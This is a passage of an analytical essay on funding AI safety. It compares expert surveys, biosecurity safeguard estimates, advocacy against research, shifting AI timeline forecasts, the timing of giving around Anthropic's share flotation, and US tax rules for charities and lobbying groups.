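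Some of the experts nominated themselves, and volunteers may also worry more than other specialists. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

The panel agreed more clearly about responsibility. For most risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 out of 5, with similar scores for governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them little responsibility. This supports putting pressure on companies and governments, although it doesn't show whether a law, an election campaign or a private briefing would work best.

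Regulating a group can also be useful even if experts assign it little responsibility. The experts assigned comparatively little to the companies that supply computing power, yet the US chip rule of November 2026 works partly by requiring licences from data centre operators, because a government can control these operators more easily than a foreign AI developer.

### How much two safeguards might achieve

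The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives estimates for specific measures. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

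The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89 percent of the increase. That reduction would avoid at least 850 expected deaths in the year (0.0085 × 100,000).

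This gives one term in the formula from the first section, the risk removed if a lever succeeds, but not the cost or the added chance of success. Suppose a $1 million campaign made it 1 percentage point more likely that both safeguards were in place in 2028. If AI had the assumed ability, the campaign would prevent at least 8.5 expected deaths that year, at no more than about $118,000 each. If the campaign added only 0.1 percentage points, each death prevented would cost ten times as much.

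Governments have only partly adopted the screening rule, so a campaign could still make progress. Orders by Presidents Biden and Trump made US federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen, but they do not cover buyers without federal money. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls for a legal requirement and expresses doubt that effective screening will arrive before high-risk models are widely available.

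The forecasters' record is mixed. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A later study found the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half of the forecasters expected at least 27 percent of novices with AI to complete all three. The actual figure was 5.2 percent, compared with 6.6 percent of novices with only the internet, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

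The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 percent for novices with AI, compared with 16 percent for the superforecasters. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that skill at forecasting matters more than knowledge of the subject. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more.

If experts overestimate the added danger fivefold, they will also overvalue the safeguards fivefold when comparing them with other levers, such as a chip location check. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

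### Dickens's case for advocacy

None of these studies rated advocacy, which Dickens concentrates on. Rethink Priorities commissioned his 2025 review as a broad survey of AI safety, but the opinions are his own. He narrowed it to advocacy about extinction risk and making advanced AI go well for animals. Two of his four top projects are talking to policymakers about extinction and writing legislation to prevent it, and the other two concern animals.

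His main argument is that too few people work on getting research adopted. AI companies fund a great deal of technical safety research, and several large funders already look for neglected topics. He thinks the companies' policy spending, however, mostly works against safety rules. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated from LinkedIn data that policy researchers outnumber policy advocates three to one. If the best opportunities are funded first, the next dollar should achieve more in advocacy. Research also tends to produce benefits slowly, and there may not be much time.

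Dickens adds that advocates have a realistic chance of winning, since the public supports regulation and only a veto stopped SB 1047. In 2025 he saw a good chance that Congress would become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections. He was probably right, given the Democratic victory, though Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

The weakest step is the estimate of the funding gap. The review's summary, which Rethink Priorities drafted and Dickens edited, cites "quick estimates" that work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10 percent as much money as research. But Dickens writes in the main text that he has not seriously tried to estimate the amounts. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group that was short of money, so he had an interest in the answer too.

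The case for advocacy depends on the size of the resource gap. If advocacy has a third of the resources of research and is otherwise just as promising, an extra dollar should achieve about three times as much there. That advantage disappears if a typical advocacy project is less than a third as likely to succeed as a research project. If advocacy has a tenth of the resources, it could be much less likely to succeed and still be the better use of an extra dollar.

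Other steps also rest on judgement. Dickens had three months and no background in policy, and he gave some large topics only an hour. He chose advocacy before looking for good research projects, so he did not examine research in the same detail, and he doubts that he would have recommended any alignment projects.

Advocacy is also less neglected than it was in 2025, if we count the money AI donors spent on the 2026 elections. But the briefings and drafting that Dickens recommends are still done on a much smaller scale.

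### The case for more research

The best reply is that advocates need something worth asking for. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 questions that they think need better answers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began moving from technical research towards policy and communications in 2023. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development. That requires knowing, for example, which computers inspectors would have to monitor during a halt and how to tell whether the computers' owners were secretly violating it.

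Like Barnett and Scher, who were not replying to him, Dickens thinks a halt would be the best outcome. He describes their agenda as the closest thing he has seen to a plan that could prevent extinction. But he thinks enough is already known to start campaigning for rules, while they put more weight on working out the details.

The events of 2026 give some support to both. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing had no finished method to offer, and SB 53's definition of a critical incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. More careful analysis might have revealed that gap, though the bill might not have passed with a broader definition. On the other hand, the monitoring software that OpenAI did not run on its July tests is an example of research that achieved nothing because nobody insisted on its use.

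Defenders of technical research can also point out that a large funding total doesn't show whether any one topic has enough money. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests of dangerous capabilities are still underfunded, even though companies, nonprofits and governments all work on them. Dickens accepts that some technical fields may be short of money and that he is poorly placed to identify them.

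Part of the dispute is about labels. Dickens counts writing legislation as advocacy, but drafting a good law means answering many of the questions that Barnett and Scher class as research. Someone who can turn a monitoring method into a legal duty with a clear test for compliance is useful on either view, so funding such people is a safer choice for a donor than funding another general report or another appeal to take AI seriously.

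### Where the rankings agree and where they don't compare

| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Did they consider extra money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 technical specialists | Research topics | Yes, $10 million over two years |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Risks and who should address them | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Safeguards against one risk | No |
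| Dickens | One reviewer | Mainly advocacy projects | Yes, but with only a rough idea of current funding |

The three panels agree most clearly about weapons and hacking. The Delphi panel ranked them among the worst risks, and the technical specialists ranked tests for them among the most promising research. The biology experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger in their field. This agreement is a good reason to take such work seriously, but the panels are not fully independent evidence, because they drew on overlapping professional circles and consisted mainly of people who already worked on the subject.

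These sources don't establish whether a test is a better investment than a law. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a severe risk may be almost impossible to reduce while a moderate one may be easy to fix. Even the $10 million question covers only half of the promise score, because the other half, the importance rating, assumes that researchers solve the whole problem. The choice of measure can also determine the result. The Center for AI Safety's research-year model gives a lobbyist a score of zero, so it could never rank Dickens's favourite projects first.

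A more useful survey would ask one panel how much $1 million spent on each lever would reduce the chance of a defined harm by a given date. O'Brien and colleagues suggest recording respondents' fields, which would show whether people rate work in their own field higher than outsiders do. Saeri and colleagues propose a Delphi study of which measures are effective and practical. The organisers could also include questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether Congress will pass a frontier AI law in 2027, and give more weight to the people who predicted best.

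## How the time left and new money change the choice

What $1 million could achieve depends on how much time is left. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters shortened their estimates of that time, some by years. In the same month Anthropic sold shares to the public, which may soon give AI safety far more money than it has had before. Both changes affect which lever gives the best return and when to fund it.

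### From 2027 to decades away

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

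Their forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. METR then published its study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

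They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The methods share some data, so they support each other less than independent forecasts would.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

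The slower view is based on how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's allowance for unclear or impossible tasks.

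A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Kokotajlo estimated in April that the length of benchmark tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, AI would need about 20 months to do as well on OpenAI's real tasks as it now does on benchmarks. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. If this continues, the fast forecasts are badly wrong.

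The two sides also disagree about why Anthropic sped up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not cause it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both explanations could be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments too. Outsiders can't settle the question, since Anthropic has released less data than OpenAI and redacted most of the best evidence from METR's study. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

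Other experts expect even slower change. Arvind Narayanan, for example, thinks AI's transformative effects will take decades. A donor therefore has to plan for a wide range of dates.

None of these dates is quite the deadline for a lever. A law already in force might still restrain a company that has automated its research, and a secret project might become unstoppable sooner than anyone expects. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of powerful AI from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can't change the outcome. He thinks humanity could pass that point in 2027 but probably won't.

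### Levers A and B with an uncertain deadline

The invented levers from the first section show how much the range matters. Each costs $2 million. Lever A is a campaign for a law that would take effect after 18 months, and its expected gain is 0.024 units of risk removed. Lever B is a training course that produces ten extra researchers, who together remove 0.01 units a year, starting at the end of the first year.

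A's gain is the same for every deadline later than 18 months, while B's keeps growing. B catches up when:

0.01 × (deadline in years − 1) = 0.024

The deadline is then 3.4 years away, so the law is the better choice only if the deadline is between 1.5 and 3.4 years away.

Suppose a donor thinks the deadline could be one, three or six years away, with chances of 30, 40 and 30 percent:

| Deadline | Chance | A's gain | B's gain |
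|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 40% | 0.024 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
| 6 years | 30% | 0.024 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 |

Multiplying each gain by its chance and adding the results gives:

A = (0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.024) + (0.3 × 0.024) = 0.0168

B = (0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.023

B is the better choice, even though A does better at the most likely deadline. A donor who planned for the average deadline of 3.3 years would wrongly choose A, because at that deadline A gains 0.024 and B gains 0.023. Planning for the average ignores the 30 percent chance that the law comes too late.

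The donor may have reasons to count effects in the six-year case for less. If w is the weight of that case compared with the others, then:

A = 0.0096 + 0.0072w

B = 0.008 + 0.015w

A is ahead when 0.0016 is greater than 0.0078w, which means w is below about 0.2. For A to be ahead, then, effects in the six-year case would have to count less than about a fifth as much as the same effects in the three-year case.

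If forecasts shorten and the chances change to 60, 30 and 10 percent, A's gain falls to 0.0096 and B's to 0.011, so B still beats the law. Levers that work within months now compare better with both. Suppose a third lever, such as computing time for an established research group, also cost $2 million and removed 0.015 units within six months, with no further effect. It would have lost to both A and B under the original chances, but it beats them under the new ones.

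### How much near deadlines should count

One argument for giving near deadlines extra weight is that fewer people will be able to help in time. If the deadline is in 2027, only today's researchers, officials and donors can do much about it. If it is in 2035, governments will have had years to act and many more people will have joined the field, so one person's contribution will probably matter less.

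It is also easier to lengthen a plan than to shorten it. Someone who prepares for danger in 2027 can still start on slower work if it hasn't arrived by 2028, but time lost by planning for 2035 can't be recovered if the danger comes early. The near future is also more predictable. We know which companies lead, who runs the relevant committees in Congress and roughly how developers train their models, and much of that may have changed by 2035.

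The main counterargument is that little can be done in a very short time. California took 23 months to go from its first frontier AI bill to its first legal duties. In the example, neither A nor B achieves anything in the one-year case, so giving that case ten times the weight would not change their ranking.

Some slow work also can't be hurried later. If the donor waits two years before funding B and the deadline turns out to be six years away, the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Waiting two years to fund A loses nothing in that case, because the law would still take effect in time, although a real campaign may lose something, for example by missing a policy window. "Urgent work first, slow work later" is therefore good advice only when the postponed work loses little by waiting.

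The choice also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Someone who thinks AI will go well if people have time to prepare should worry most about early deadlines, since they carry most of the remaining danger. But someone who thinks an early deadline would almost certainly end in disaster has more reason to work on later ones, where effort is more likely to change the outcome.

Two people with the same forecast may sensibly do different things. An employee of an AI company can influence its decisions this month, whereas a first-year student will probably have much more influence in ten years. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case events take longer. Few single projects could avoid both problems, but a donor who makes several grants can do so by funding some work that helps immediately and some that becomes more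 valuable over time.

### Brundage's case for triage

Miles Brundage concluded in early 2026 that AI policy had to become much more selective. In late 2024 he had written that the US needed comprehensive regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. He now hopes at best to "80/20" the problem, and he isn't sure that even this is possible. By "80/20" he means removing 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort that slower AI progress and an earlier start would have allowed.

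He would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as an AI-designed biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover or a lasting global dictatorship. He expects society to fail to prevent many lesser disasters, including an unjust economic transition, widespread addiction to AI and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. He would also like to see good solutions to these, but doubts that policymakers will manage even the minimum.

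Triage makes sense for a regulator with few staff or a donor with one grant to give, but it is harder to apply to a political campaign. Hoes and Gilardi found that people worry more about AI's present harms than about catastrophe, so a bill that ignores jobs and chatbots may attract fewer supporters. Its sponsors may have to include some issues Brundage would leave out.

Brundage also rejects waiting for a better political moment. He thinks officials who say that Congress is broken, or that nothing happens in an election year, help make it true. Congress did not pass a frontier AI law before the November elections, as the pessimists expected. That result is also consistent with his view, because a common belief that effort is useless would produce it too.

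### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the company and some shareholders sold $81 billion worth at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this pledge at $112 billion based on the opening price, which implies a combined stake of about $140 billion.

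Anthropic is also giving 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund and matching its employees' gifts of shares. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each one given by newer employees.

| Promised money | Estimated value | Share price used |
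|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $83 |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | About $95 |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Depends on the date of the gift |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $53 billion | Depends on the date of the gift |

Most of this money will take time to arrive. Mint reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that they must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

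The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they may transfer up to 29 percent of their shares from about mid-May 2027 at the latest, and the rest about a year after the flotation. At the opening price, 29 percent would be worth about $41 billion.

Much of the money will go to other causes. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for it, and the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment, of $200 million, is for studying AI's effect on workers. But even a small share would be a large sum for AI safety. One percent of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would be $112 million a year. That is more than the $102 million in large grants that MATS, BlueDot and Redwood Research received in 2025, some of which was meant to last several years.

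The founders may also give less than their pledges now suggest. Anthropic's share price could fall before they can sell, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Giving now or later

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a formal model of this choice in 2022, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In their model, funders can invest their money or spend it on research and on influence. A simplified version has three parts:

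- money next year = (money now − spending) × (1 + investment return)
- useful work next year = existing work that is still useful + work that this year's spending buys
- value of a spending plan = the sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well, given the useful work done by then)

Each extra dollar that funders spend in a year buys less work than the one before, so spending very fast is wasteful. But if they spend slowly, they risk AGI arriving before they have used the money. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3 percent.

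Shorter deadlines strengthen the case for spending now. If there is a 30 percent chance that the deadline passes within a year, a dollar saved for next year has a 70 percent chance of being useful. It would have to grow by 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to match a dollar spent now. This assumes that the donor can find work to fund that would help before the deadline.

The expected growth in donations is another reason not to save. Suppose that AI safety receives $200 million this year and $600 million in two years, and that an extra dollar achieves a third as much once the total has tripled. A donor who invests a dollar at 7 percent a year will then have $1.14, but it will achieve only what 38 cents would today. These numbers are invented, and the loss would be smaller if good new organisations appeared as fast as the money.

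Donors still have reasons to keep some money in reserve. By the summer of 2027 they will know whether the White House accord's signatories met their first deadlines and what the new Congress is willing to pass. A group with cash in hand can also hire lawyers and policy writers in the week after an incident, when a grant application would take too long. These reasons support only a modest reserve. A donor who expects much richer donors to arrive soon has little reason to save for the distant future.

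The new money also makes people who can spend it well more valuable. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If a grant adviser directs $20 million a year and makes it achieve 10 percent more, the improvement is worth $2 million a year, probably several times the adviser's salary. Distributing $1 billion a year would take 50 such advisers. They need to know the field well enough to recognise a weak proposal, so they would come from the same small pool of experienced people as mentors and auditors.

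Donors can therefore prepare now by training grant advisers and helping good organisations to grow. According to KSL, the anti-poverty charity GiveDirectly did something similar. It spent months identifying what would stop it from growing quickly, then secured investment for a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need to receive its payments. AI safety is more likely to be short of senior staff, and finding them takes longer.

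### Donors with a stake in the outcome

Money from AI companies' staff brings conflicts of interest. If a strict law or a long pause reduced Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $11 billion. A group that hopes for some of this money may hesitate to call for such a law, even if no donor mentions it. The problem would be worst for evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a large gift from Anthropic's employees would raise much the same doubts as payment would.

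Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares before they choose what to fund, or by letting independent advisers choose. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. However, the amount the nonprofit can give still depends on the share price while it holds the shares.

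Another reason to sell early is that Anthropic's shares will probably be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when donors will have the least time to use the money.

The money may also hurt the groups that take it politically. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to some of Anthropic's founders and staff. A group that needs Republican votes for a federal law might reasonably prefer many small donors to one large gift from Anthropic's founders. Independent donors are also the obvious people to fund groups that criticise Anthropic.

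### Charities, lobbying groups and tax

In the US, donors can deduct gifts to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. Under one common test, even the largest charity can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. A group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it.

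Since 2026, a deduction has saved people in the top tax bracket at most 35 cents per dollar. A deductible gift of $1 million cuts such a donor's federal tax by up to $350,000, so it costs them about $650,000. Without a deduction, giving that $650,000 to a lobbying group funds only $650,000 of work. The lobbying group therefore has to achieve about 54 percent more per dollar (1 ÷ 0.65) to be the better choice for this donor.

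Most Americans, by contrast, take the standard deduction instead of itemizing, and since 2026 they have been able to deduct only the first $1,000 they give to charity, or $2,000 for a couple. Above that limit, giving to a charity saves them no more tax than giving to a lobbying group. Some people in the field therefore argue that small donors should fund the lobbying groups and leave the charities to the rich.

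Anthropic's money may strengthen this argument. Olson reports that the Public Benefit Fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. If Anthropic's matching gifts also go only to charities, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million can direct $4 million to a charity for about $650,000. A lobbying group would then have to achieve more than six times as much per dollar to match the charity.

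The argument assumes the lobbying group is good, which a small donor may find hard to judge because lobbyists do much of their work in private. The tax difference doesn't mean rich donors should avoid lobbying groups. If advocacy is as short of money as Dickens thinks, a 54 percent disadvantage may be too small to change a rich donor's choice, at least without a matching gift.
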